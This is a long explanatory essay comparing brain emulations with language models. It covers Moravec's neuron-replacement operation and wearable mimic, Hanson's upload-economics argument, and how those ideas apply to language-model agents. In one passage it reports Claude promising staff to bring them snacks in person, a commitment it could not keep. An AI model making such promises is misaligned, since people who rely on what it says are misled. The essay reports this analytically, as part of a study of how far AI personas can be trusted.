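# Brain emulations and language models as copies of human minds

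## What a brain emulation is and what a language model is

A whole-brain emulation, also called an upload, is software that reproduces the state of a particular brain and the internal processes that change that state, and so behaves as that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human being. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Loosely speaking, an emulation of a person copies the workings of one human brain, while a language model copies regularities in what a great many people have written.

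### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Neurons are the signalling cells of the brain, and a human brain has about 86 billion of them. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a longer fibre, the axon, towards other cells. Neurons signal to each other at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical, a neurotransmitter, that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength and change with use, and most neuroscientists think a good part of memory lies in those changes. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000 and a mouse about 70 million.

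A connectome maps a brain's wiring but omits much else. Nearly all connectomes come from electron microscopes, which reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a given cell responds to a given signal. Two brains with the same wiring could therefore behave differently.

### How an emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea of brain emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. It divides the work into scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model.

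The methods that have so far produced connectomes work only on dead tissue, and they destroy it. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives equal weight to recording neural activity, which has to happen earlier, while the animal is alive. Researchers use electrodes or fluorescent markers to record which neurons fire, when, and in response to what. They need these recordings because the slices alone do not show how the cells behave.

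In the second step, image-processing programs align the slices, follow each fibre from one slice to the next and find the synapses, and people correct the mistakes. Modellers then write an equation for every neuron. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a digital neuron as a formula for how a cell responds to its inputs; a fairly simple one has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable values. Modellers set those values so that the digital cell fires as the real cells did in the recordings.

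Running the model means calculating what each neuron does in a small step of time, given its current state and the signals it receives. The results become the inputs for the next step. A brain also needs something to sense and something to move, so an emulation requires a simulated body and surroundings, or a robot. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, did a small part of this for the fruit fly. They fed artificial sugar signals into the digital taste neurons of a model built on the fly's wiring diagram and let the activity spread. The patterns of activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, although Schons notes that the team had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response.

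Early emulations will probably not meet the "particular" part of the definition. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many individuals to get enough, so the first emulations would be of a generic mouse or a generic human, without the memories and character of any one individual.

### How a language model works

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens. A token is often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rarer one, so "letter" may be one token and "epistolary" several. The model's vocabulary, the complete list of tokens, usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each token has its own number because the next stage operates on numbers.

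That stage is a network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions with some simple non-linear operations in between. It takes in the numbers for the text so far and outputs, for every token in the vocabulary, a probability that it comes next. After "Thank you for your", a well-trained model gives sizeable probabilities to "help" and "letter" and almost none to "giraffe". The full set of probabilities is the model's output distribution. To write, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

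The probabilities depend on the weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the network a stretch of existing text, most of it by human writers, and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next. A procedure called backpropagation works out which small change to each weight would have made the right token more probable. The program makes these changes and moves on to more text, over trillions of tokens in the largest models. Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, an introduction for general readers, that the predictions improve as developers scale this process up.

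Engineers call such programs neural networks, and a weight loosely resembles the strength of a synapse because it scales a signal passing from one unit to another. In his 2026 essay, Schons estimates that the largest language models of late 2025 had about a trillion weights, roughly the number of adjustable values a mouse brain would need at 10,000 per neuron. This compares only size, because pretraining on text doesn't involve measuring a brain, and so no weight in a language model represents a synapse in an actual brain.

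A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because the texts it learned from include exam papers. To turn it into an assistant, developers add post-training. They train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and so makes similar outputs more likely. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

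Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many different characters in pretraining, because the text it must predict comes from many different people and also contains fictional ones. Post-training then draws out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, the user interacts with a persona, or character expressed in the text, and the network is somewhat like the character's author or an actor playing it. This is a hypothesis from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, though they survey a range of evidence for it. Readers who doubt it can still use the distinction between the network and the character.

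### Two ways to answer a letter

Suppose Anna's cousin writes to invite her to his wedding. She reads the letter, thinks of the long journey, and remembers a quarrel over their grandmother's house that neither has mentioned in writing. She decides to stay at home, thinks of a polite way to decline, and writes back.

An emulation of Anna would rerun the brain processes that produced the answer. Its operators would feed an image of the letter to the simulated visual neurons. Activity would spread through a copy of her neural connections, including those that store her memory of the quarrel, and signals to a simulated hand would make it write the reply.

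A language model has learned from many letters what replies usually look like. When asked to decline the invitation, it computes which words are likely to follow and produces thanks, congratulations and regret. Its reply might match the emulation's word for word. The two would differ when the answer depends on something that was never written down. If the cousin writes again to ask what is really wrong, the emulation can draw on its memory of the quarrel, while the model can only offer a typical reason for trouble between cousins. Anna's earlier letters would help the model match her tone and perhaps guess at a coolness between them, but it would mention the house only by luck.

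Zanichelli and colleagues use a similar case, a language model trained on one person's diary. They argue that a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of its writer's brain. In their view, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They are right about the missing information but slightly overstate the emulation's reliability. People also fill gaps in memory with plausible inventions, and a faithful copy would remember and misremember as the original person does.

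Max Schons, a physician and the project lead of the State of Brain Emulation report, drew the same distinction in May 2026. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article from the Allen Institute, which took part in the report, he says that language models are "brain simulators" in one sense, since they can reproduce some of the ways people behave. He adds that they do not process information with the architecture of a human brain, which an emulation would have to replicate. In his essay of the same year, he writes that language models are "not brain simulators" and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without the feathers and muscles of birds. The two statements differ only in how he uses the word "simulator", which in the first covers anything that matches outward behaviour and in the second also requires a similar architecture. To avoid this ambiguity, "imitation" here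 means reproducing a system's output without requiring the same inner workings. A language model imitates in this sense.

### A short chronology

The idea of emulation is much older than any useful language model. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined artificial parts gradually taking over the brain's functions. Technical proposals date from the 1980s, when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, which he dates to October 1988 in *After Life* (Moravec 1989).

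| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Researchers publish the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, the first of any animal. |
| 1988 | Moravec's *Mind Children* describes the gradual replacement of a living brain by software. |
| 1989 | Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, analyses how one might map every connection in a human brain, and expects it within a few decades. |
| 1994 | Robin Hanson, later an economist, examines what copyable minds would do to the economy. |
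| 2005 | The Blue Brain Project begins work on a digital rodent brain. |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom publish their roadmap, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. |
| 2013 | The European Union launches the Human Brain Project, with roughly €1 billion over ten years. |
| 2018 | OpenAI releases the first of its GPT language models. |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and language models reach a mass public. |
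| 2024 | The Berkeley team publishes its fruit fly model. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulates 86 billion simplified neurons. |
| 2025 | The Allen Institute and its partners release a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The State of Brain Emulation report appears. |
| 2026 | The Allen Institute puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away. |

The Fudan simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but it was not an emulation of one. Its makers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells. According to Schons, the simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of biological time.

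### Why the difference matters

Some supporters of brain emulation hoped to see uploads before any superhuman artificial intelligence, a strategy known as "uploads first", because they thought uploads would be safer. They reasoned that an upload would be a human mind with familiar kinds of motives, while a machine designed from scratch might not have such motives. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a forum summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes systems by how much of the brain their designers copy. A very close copy is an emulation, while a system that borrows only a few key insights might be very unlike humans. Schons also came to the field hoping that AI models would fit human values better if they took their thought and behaviour directly from human brains. He now says he is less certain of this, given the speed of AI development.

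Some people now make a similar claim about language models. Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about AI systems, which means thinking about an assistant's psychology much as one would think about a person's. Supporters of uploads expect an upload to be like a human because it would have the same mechanism, but Marks and colleagues' reason is that an assistant's character comes from a model of human writing.

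It is hard to say how much to trust that second kind of likeness. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the same post, reports that Claude once told the company's staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A listener could have relied on this promise from a human colleague about as much as on that colleague's other promises, but Claude has no body and could not have done what it said. An upload could let people down too, since it would copy a person's faults, but anyone who had known the original would have some idea of which faults to expect.

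## Moravec's two ways to copy a person: replacing tissue and watching behaviour

Hans Moravec described a way to copy a person's brain mechanism and a way to copy their behaviour in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986). The first is an operation that replaces a living brain with software piece by piece. For readers who dislike surgery, he then proposed a wearable computer that learns to act like its owner. The operation became better known. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, Strout (1994) used the name "Moravec procedure" only for the surgery, and wrote that its complications "boggle the mind".

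According to Moravec's own list of *Publications*, the essay comes from a Yale symposium in March 1986 and was printed in 1987. Moravec had already described the operation and the wearable computer in *Robots That Rove* (1984), in almost the same words but without the essay's long argument about personal identity. *Mind Children* (1988) almost certainly describes both too. *After Life*, an article Moravec adapted from that book, describes the surgery and says only that other, less gradual methods are conceivable. But the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, complained that Moravec let a person's identity pass to a computer that had "merely acquired masses of information about oneself", a description that fits the wearable computer but not the surgery.

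### The operation

The patient lies in an operating theatre, fully conscious, with a numbed skull. A computer powerful enough to run a human mind stands nearby, with no program in it yet. In the 1986 version, a robot surgeon picks a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain and scans its structure and chemistry without harming it. The surgeon writes a program that models how the clump behaves and runs it on a small part of the computer. Fine wires from the edges of the clump give the program the same inputs as the cells. The cells and the program run side by side for a while, and the surgeon and the patient compare them.

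Next the surgeon inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. In one position they let the living cells signal to their neighbours, and in the other they connect the program instead. The patient switches the relays back and forth with a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, takes out the clump and moves on to the next. By the end the skull is empty, and according to Moravec the patient has not lost even a train of thought.

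In *After Life* the surgeon works through the brain in thin layers. A hand packed with microscopic instruments rests on the surface and reads the signals of the tissue below, and a screen highlights every discrepancy between those signals and the ones a program simulates. The surgeon adjusts the program until the match is "nearly perfect". While the patient holds down a button, electrodes in the hand replace the tissue's output with the program's. Once the patient is satisfied, tiny tools cut the layer away and the hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre. When the surgeon finally lifts the hand out, the patient's body dies and the simulation wakes in an artificial one.

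Moravec's surgeon starts with a scan and what Moravec calls a "comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", then finishes the program for each clump of neurons by comparing its output with the tissue's. The program need not work the same way inside as the tissue it replaces, so the operation copies the brain's mechanism only at the next scale up, where clumps exchange signals. A brain of 86 billion neurons would have about 860 million clumps of 100 neurons each, and every program would have to match the signals passing in and out of its clump.

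### The mimic

The wearable computer, perhaps in the form of glasses, starts with the "universals of human mentality", its owner's genetic makeup and whatever details of her life are easy to get. She wears it through the prime of her life. It records what she says and does, and perhaps her brainwaves, and its program learns to predict her every response. Moravec calls the result an "excellent mimic", which can soon fool her friends on the phone. When she dies, someone installs it in a mechanical body, and it takes over her life and responsibilities. Developers who now build a model of one person from her records follow much the same order, usually starting with a program that has already learned from many other people.

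The same essay also proposes a method between the mimic and the operation. A surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and connects both ends to a computer. The computer passes the signals on, learns to predict them, and begins to add its own. It gradually takes over as the brain ages and dies. Like the mimic, its program learns from observation, but it observes signals inside the head.

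### What the button and the telephone can show

Penrose doubts that the button would give decisive evidence, because even the patient, who ought to know better than anyone, might not know whether her mind has changed. He argues that many parts of the brain work so subtly that she might well fail to notice when a small one has stopped altogether. As the surgeon removes more tissue, less of her remains to notice anything, and her awareness could fade away without her complaining at any stage.

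A control experiment would support him, at least for single clumps. Suppose the surgeon secretly leaves some of the programs switched off, so that the button only disconnects 100 neurons. Hardly anyone would feel the loss of one part in 860 million, so the patient would approve the inactive program as readily as the working one. The useful evidence comes from comparing the program's signals with the neurons' beforehand. Moravec's own essay gives an even better reason for caution. He writes that when surgeons first cut the corpus callosum to treat epilepsy, the patients showed no apparent side effects. Subtle experiments later showed that a patient who had just read the word "brush" could find the brush among other objects with the right hand but not with the left. If people can lose the main connection between the halves of their brain and notice almost nothing, a patient's report of no difference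 is weak evidence that the program works.

If the programs replacing larger pieces of the brain send out the right signals, the patient will keep saying "no difference" whatever has happened to her awareness. Penrose describes the philosopher John Searle's view that a simulated brain could control a robot just as a person would and still feel nothing. Searle and Moravec would expect the same reports from the patient, so pressing the button can't settle their disagreement.

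Friends on the phone are in some ways better judges. Nobody is removing parts of their brains while they decide, and they judge a whole person, over as many conversations as they like. A switched-off mimic would fool none of them. But they can't judge anything the person would never have told them. If Anna's quarrel with her cousin over the house happened years before she put the glasses on, the mimic could only guess at it from her later behaviour, and friends who had never heard of the quarrel wouldn't notice a wrong guess.

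Timing is also a problem. The phone calls take place while Anna is alive and still giving the program new examples. The hard part begins after her death, when the program has to deal with a mechanical body, grieving relatives and events unlike any it has seen her handle.

### From matching parts to a matching whole

Moravec never sets out in steps why a series of local replacements should add up to a copy of the whole. The argument he needs is roughly this:

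1. A clump of neurons affects the rest of the brain only through the signals that cross its edges.
2. For every clump, the surgeon can write a program that sends out the signals the clump would have sent, whatever inputs arrive.
3. So when the surgeon swaps a clump for its program, the rest of the brain carries on as it would have done.
4. The next clump therefore receives the inputs it would have received anyway, and the surgeon can repeat the swap until no tissue remains.
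5. So the finished program sends the muscles the signals that the brain would have sent.

The reasoning is sound if premises 1 and 2 hold exactly for every input a clump could receive. The surgeon's checks are evidence only of a close match on the inputs that arrived during the operation.

Small errors may accumulate. As an illustration, if every neuron fired once a second and the programs got one pulse in a million wrong, a single clump would make a mistake about once in three hours. A check lasting a few minutes would probably miss it, but the whole brain would make 86,000 mistakes a second. Scattered mistakes might be lost in the ordinary noise, since living neurons are unreliable too. Mistakes that all go the same way are more dangerous. If the surgeon's software makes every cell slightly too excitable, each clump could pass its test and the finished patient could still have a seizure.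 Moravec's surgeon would struggle to detect this, because the button switches only the newest piece and the earlier tissue has already gone. A more cautious surgeon would keep the old tissue alive and add a second button that switches every replaced clump at once.

A brief test also misses whatever happens slowly. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, says that most of the brain's memory is stored in molecular adjustments at the synapses. Some of these adjustments take hours or days, but the patient presses the button only for moments. A program with the right strength for every synapse but no rule for changing those strengths might pass, leaving the patient with all her old memories but unable to form lasting new ones. Some circuits matter mainly in sleep, hunger or fright, and may never be active during the operation. Premise 1 also needs revising, because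 brain cells release some chemicals that drift to neighbours with which they share no synapse. The surgeon would have to count these chemicals among the signals and find a way to deliver them.

Moravec could grant all of this and ask for longer tests and better connections, but those wouldn't answer Penrose's deeper objection. Penrose believes that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can calculate. If he is right, premise 2 is false and no amount of adjustment would make it true. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec says he sees no good scientific evidence for such a limit. He adds that if there is one, engineers will eventually find some human or animal skill that robots can't master even when their computers are powerful enough to match the whole brain. That is a reasonable test of abilities, but it can't address Searle's worry that a machine could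 have every human skill and no awareness.

### Merged programs

Moravec's account of the surgery allows the copy to depart from the brain's mechanism. Occasionally, he says, several of the clump programs become "a single equivalent but more efficient program". The merged program must still match the inputs and outputs of the group it replaces, but the signals that used to pass between those clumps need not exist anywhere in the computer.

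Later in the essay Moravec explains this kind of equivalence with a story about the mathematician Gauss, whose teacher told him as a boy to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss noticed that they form fifty pairs (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on), each adding up to 101, so the answer is 50 × 101 = 5,050. Optimising compilers, which rewrite programs to run faster, use related tricks and can make a program unrecognisable without changing its results. Moravec holds that a person would survive such a rewriting: "Soul is in the mathematical equivalence, not in any particular detail of the process."

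The Gauss example is awkward for Moravec. A child adding the numbers one at a time can say, if interrupted after the first thirty, that she has reached 465, a number Gauss never had in his head. The two methods are equivalent only as long as nobody asks about the intermediate steps, and people constantly ask each other such questions, when they want to know what someone is thinking or why he hesitated. A merged program would have to answer them as the brain would, so it would have to keep many intermediate states. Moravec doesn't say how many, and he sets no limit to the merging. If a surgeon merged all 860 million programs into one, it would need to match the brain only at the nerves leading in and out, which is very nearly the mimic's task.

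Moravec's estimates of the necessary hardware already assume coarse programs. He starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends about a million results to the brain ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for each result, or a billion a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so in *After Life* he multiplies by 10,000 as a compromise and arrives at 10 trillion instructions a second. In 1998 he used the ratio of volumes alone and raised the figure to 100 trillion. Penrose thought such extrapolations deserved little weight because too little was known about the parts of the brain.

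The higher figure allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec concedes is probably too few to simulate a real one. He means it for efficient programs that imitate groups of a thousand neurons, ten times the size of the clumps on the operating table. In *Ripples and Puddles*, which he put on the web in 2000, he writes that coarser programs need less computing but are harder to find. He adds that anyone with good neuron models and a wiring diagram could simply run the network. This is close to Robin Hanson's argument for emulation.

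### Is the copy the same person?

Even if a copy behaves exactly like the original, someone may object that it is a new person and that the original is dead. This objection rests on what Moravec calls body identity, the view that a person is the particular stuff of a human body and survives only while that stuff continues. He defends pattern identity, the view that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", whatever machinery carries them.

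Moravec argues for pattern identity with a matter transmitter, a science-fiction machine that scans a traveller atom by atom, takes him apart and sends the description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate out of local atoms. If body identity is right, the machine kills everyone who steps into it, whereas under pattern identity they travel. With two receivers there would be two duplicates, and he holds that both are the traveller on arrival, just as the sentence "I am not jelly" is one message however many books contain it. But a person is also a process, so the duplicates soon begin to differ. In his view, destroying one of them immediately after arrival kills nobody, but destroying one a year later is murder.

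The comparison with a message explains the view well but does little to prove it. We can count many copies of a message as one message because no copy has anything to lose. But a minute after arrival, each of the two travellers has a life to lose, and might take little comfort in the other's survival. Moravec expects this reaction and attributes it to an instinct from the time when everyone had only one copy. He may be right about the instinct's origin, but that doesn't show that the instinct is mistaken.

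The mimic does not fit easily under "pattern and process". It is trained to reproduce what Anna says and does, but the process it uses need not resemble the one in her head. Moravec nevertheless presents it as another way to transfer a mind, and does not suggest that it would preserve less of her than the surgery does. This is justified only under the looser standard he uses for merged programs, which allows the process to change as long as the results stay the same.

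Moravec suggests that a superintelligent reader with a complete description of a person could work out that person's life in thought, skipping the dull parts as novelists do, and that the person would feel as real as in any other medium. Marks and colleagues similarly compare a language model to the author of the character it writes. But Moravec's reader starts with a complete description of one individual, which no language model has.

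The looser standard still requires the results to be the same, and a run of successful phone calls is weak evidence of that. The calls show only some of what Anna says to her friends, and they leave out what she would do with a secret or in an emergency. The operation, before any merging, has a much stronger claim to preserve her because its programs have to match her brain at hundreds of millions of places, including many whose signals never lead to observable speech or movement.

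## Hanson's argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

Moravec gave his surgeon a thorough knowledge of the brain's organisation. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people could copy a brain without it. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, describes an upload as software with human-level intelligence whose makers understand very little about the brain beyond its smallest working parts. He had nine years of AI research behind him when he wrote the essay, and Moravec commented on a draft. The argument runs roughly like this:

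1. Designing an intelligent system from scratch may be one of the hardest design tasks people ever attempt.
2. Computers will reach the processing power of a human brain whether or not anyone can write an intelligent program for them.
3. Researchers will learn to divide the brain into small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and to model each kind of unit well enough.
4. They will also learn to take a brain apart and record every unit, its internal state and its connections.
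5. A model that combines all this will respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain.
6. So people could have human-level software before they know how to write it.

Hanson calls premise 1 his impression and admits that many AI researchers disagree. He defends premise 3 with physics. A small piece of brain is finite and responds only to what reaches it locally, so some manageable description of its behaviour ought to exist. Brains also tolerate small disturbances. Someone who drinks a coffee or bumps her head is still recognisably herself, so a model of her with errors of about that size might be recognisably her too. These arguments suggest that a good enough model exists, but they don't show how to find one, and Hanson concedes that the search may be hard. They also leave open how small the model's units must be, a question that Sandberg and Bostrom took up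 in 2008.

In premise 5, Hanson requires only that the copy have the same general behaviour as the original, not every detail of it. A copy of Anna need not choose the same word at the same moment as Anna would have, since Anna herself might choose a different one on another day.

Hanson's view that brain emulation would arrive before AI is harder to defend. He expects AI to be difficult because the brain is complex and people are slow to understand it, but the same complexity could delay the modelling of neurons. His argument requires people to understand the brain's small parts before they understand the whole. In 1994 he thought this "rather likely", but he was uncertain enough to title his paper "If Uploads Come First".

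### Porting a program nobody understands

Hanson compares uploading to porting, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. Suppose a company's payroll program runs on a machine from the 1970s, and the people who wrote it have retired. Engineers could study the pay rules and write a new program. They could also write software that makes a modern computer carry out the old machine's instructions, and then run the old program unchanged. For this they need to know what each instruction, such as "add" or "jump", does on the old machine, but they don't need to understand the pay rules.

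In the comparison, the behaviour of the small brain units corresponds to the old machine's instructions, and the brain's larger organisation corresponds to the payroll program. Someone designing AI from scratch is like the engineer who starts again from the pay rules.

The comparison shows that knowing the parts can be enough to reproduce the whole. But the old computer came with a manual listing a limited number of instructions, each of which does the same thing every time. Neurons have no manual, so researchers have to work out what they do from recordings. The payroll program is also stored in a file that engineers can copy without error. A brain has no separate file to copy, because the synapses that do the computing also hold the memories. Researchers can only get the program by measuring the synapses, and any measurement errors would end up in the copy.

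Computer engineers also deliberately keep each instruction simple and separate from the rest, so that programmers can ignore the electronics underneath. Evolution had no such reason to keep the parts of a brain simple and separate. Those parts may still be easier to understand than the whole, but the comparison with porting software doesn't establish that they are.

### Emulation as imitation of small parts

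An emulation is an imitation in the same sense as a language model, but it imitates very small parts of the brain. If the parts in Hanson's argument are neurons, the model of each neuron has to respond as the neuron would, but it doesn't have to contain anything that works like the neuron's proteins.

Hanson does ask for slightly more than a match between inputs and outputs. Each unit has an internal state, and the model must get right how that state changes. The same incoming pulse may make a neuron fire or leave it silent, depending on how close it already was to firing. If *s* is the state, *x* the input and *y* the output, a unit model consists of two rules:

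- new *s* = *f*(*s*, *x*)
- *y* = *g*(*s*, *x*)

But the modeller decides what *s* includes. It might need only one number for how close the cell is to firing and one for the strength of each synapse, with no record of the molecules responsible. The state has to let the model produce the correct later outputs, and it has to correspond to something a brain scan can detect. Below that level of detail, the model can work in any way.

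An emulation and a language model differ in the size of what they imitate. An emulation matches billions of small parts of one person. Moravec's wearable mimic matches one large part, the person as others see her, and a language model matches the writing of a great many people.

Matching a brain's small parts helps most in situations the person has never faced. Suppose Anna wakes in a hotel and finds the corridor full of smoke. A program trained on her past behaviour has to predict her reaction from how she acted in calmer moments. But each of her neurons still receives pulses from its usual neighbours, mostly at rates it has received before, and only the pattern across the whole brain is new. If researchers have tested the neuron models over a neuron's full working range, the emulation should cope with the fire about as well as Anna would.

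This protection is incomplete because a fire also brings fumes and a rush of stress hormones, and models based on recordings from calm animals may simulate their effects inaccurately. Hanson writes that early uploads with a poor model of how hormones regulate emotion would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

An emulation can also include things a person has never expressed, such as Anna's memory of the quarrel. Neurons come in types, so recordings from one cell help researchers model many similar cells, whereas there is only one Anna to observe. The drawback is that someone has to measure the state of every unit in her brain, while the developers of a language model can start with text that people have already written.

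### Language models came without understanding too

Hanson's essay contrasts two ways to get intelligent software, writing it and porting it. Developers made language models in a third way, by writing a training procedure that set the weights using text they supplied. They didn't first have to work out how people think, and Hanson's uploaders wouldn't have to either.

Premise 1 can therefore be true without giving uploads a head start. Perhaps nobody could ever write by hand a program that answers letters, explains tax law and corrects computer code. Developers trained a network instead, and the growth in computing power that Hanson expected to make uploads possible also made this training possible.

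The two methods require different knowledge. An uploader must know how neurons behave and how to read their states from tissue, while the developer of a language model must know which training procedures work and what text to use. Both lack insight into thought, so this can't be a reason to trust one method more than the other.

### Copies of a contract lawyer

Hanson devotes most of the essay to what would happen once uploads could work. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016) he calls them ems, meaning working brain emulations considered as people and workers. His economic analysis starts from the fact that anyone with the right equipment can copy an em along with her training, so the copy doesn't have to grow up or go to law school.

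Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind either way whether there are more people like her, and she will keep her job and her spouse, so the copy will start with little except its skills. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy would have to earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living and repay any loan for its new brain and body.

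As an invented example, suppose human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. A copy of one uploaded lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run and finance, and she would consider life worth living with another $5,000 to spend. While the going wage is above $15,000, she and her copies have reason to agree to more copies. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the wage keeps falling until it reaches about $15,000. Lawyers who expected $80,000 lose their work long before then, and a large share of all contract lawyers could end up being copies of this one woman. Hanson points out that a few uploads who reason this way are enough to push wages down this far, as long as they can't band together to keep wages up.

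Uploads could also enter trades that no upload had trained for. A copy could borrow money to learn the trade, and its own copies would arrive already trained. Hanson compares this to software, which is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. Some families of copies might charge well above their running cost to recover what they spent on training, and might decide centrally how many copies to make to protect the price. *The Age of Em* adds spurs, short-lived copies that an em makes for a few hours' work and that end or retire afterwards.

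Hanson expects total wealth to rise even as wages fall, and he argues that almost everyone could gain. Humans who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. These gains depend heavily on who owns what. His example assumes that most people hold about the same mix of assets, and he admits that they might not diversify their savings in time.

He sounds more worried about this in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay. He divides the world into AIs, the owners of AIs and of the things AIs need, and everyone else, and puts almost everyone alive today in the last group. If AI took over the economy suddenly, these people would lose most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He recommends insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of the kinds of assets the owners hold if AI suddenly took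 most jobs. So he claims only that good institutions could bring about the general gain he described in 1994.

### How copying could change what uploads value

An upload begins with the values of the person whose brain it copies. But Hanson expected the values of uploads as a group to become different from those most people have now, perhaps very fast.

Hanson starts from the premise that few people who would make productive uploads are willing to work for a bare living. If the mix of attitudes among uploads stayed fixed, copying would soon stop, because hardly anyone would want more copies at such low pay. But the few who are willing keep copying themselves, so their share grows. Suppose one lawyer in 1,000 will accept the lowest wage, and her copies double every month while the other 999 lawyers make none. After ten months there are 1,024 of her, more than all the others combined, though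 no one has changed her mind about what pay to accept.

Investors would speed this up. Those who lend money for copies would want it back, so Hanson expects them to look for capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values". He also mentions cruder methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, which experimenters could try repeatedly on copies with the same starting point. He thinks somebody would use these methods if they worked, though he doesn't recommend them and suspects that ordinary people differ enough to make them unnecessary.

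Hanson expects that in the long run, selection will favour uploads whose choices bring their line of copies the greatest financial return. An upload who made copies merely because she liked having them would do well at first but lose out later. One who was too shy about copying would also lose out. Uploads wouldn't necessarily be as poor as possible, but they would spend less on pleasures that didn't help production. If a copy took on a risky venture, ran out of money and lost its computer, many people would say it had died. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who regard this as something like forgetting a party because they drank too much.

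This prediction depends on fairly free copying and strong competition. A government that limited copies could slow the change, but Hanson thinks that without a world government, or firm agreements between countries, uploads would develop somewhere else. He also points out that in the early stages, selection can pick only from the people who have uploaded, and after that values can change only as fast as people change with age or under extreme conditions. The first dominant uploads would therefore be unusual human beings, with motives that some living person already had. Later generations might be harder to recognise as human. Anyone who prefers uploads to other AI because they start out human, as supporters of "uploads first" do, has to explain what would stop this process.

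Hanson is equally doubtful about biological descendants. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a 2023 blog post, he says that most people who replied to him worried far more about AI with the wrong values than about humans with the wrong values, and could say little about why.

### Which consequences need a human inside

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act over many steps, for example by running code and reading the results. Such agents are easy to copy, since an operator can run the same weights on as many computers as are available. Some of the consequences Hanson describes require only that workers be easy to copy, while others depend on the copied worker being a person.

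| Consequence for uploads | What it needs | Does it fit language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|
| One trained worker quickly becomes many | Cheap copying | Yes |
| The price of work falls towards the cost of running a copy | Cheap copying and competition | Yes, if several developers compete |
| Copies of a few originals do most of the work in a trade | Cheap copying and costly training | Yes |
| A thief who steals one copy can make millions | Cheap copying | Yes, for stolen weights |
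| Office work goes before manual work | A worker without a good body | Yes |
| Selection changes the values of the workforce | Copies that differ, and someone to choose among them | Partly |
| A worker moves into a new trade by learning on the job | A human ability to learn | Partly |
| The worker decides whether a copy's life would be worth living | A person | No clear counterpart |
| The worker may go mad without a body, or after centuries of experience | A human brain | No |

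In his Quillette essay, Hanson applies the wage argument to AI in general. He expects AIs' wages to stay near subsistence because AIs can multiply so easily. For a language model, subsistence means computers and electricity. The invented lawyer wanted $5,000 a year beyond her running costs, but a language model draws no wage and has no household to support, so competition could push the price of its work below that of an em's. But only someone who has the weights can copy a language model, so a few developers who keep their weights secret could charge well above cost, much as Hanson's families of copies could by limiting their own numbers.

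Selection also works differently for language models, because developers can retrain a model as well as choose between versions of it, while Hanson's investors choose among people who already exist. In the Quillette essay, he says that an AI's makers and customers roughly choose the values that its actions express. These values could therefore change faster than an upload's, and in directions that no living person's values have taken. Hanson also predicts that uploads will come to value life even when it is hard, because those who don't will refuse to make copies. This prediction doesn't apply to language models, since developers can copy a model without asking it, so copying alone doesn't favor models that value life.

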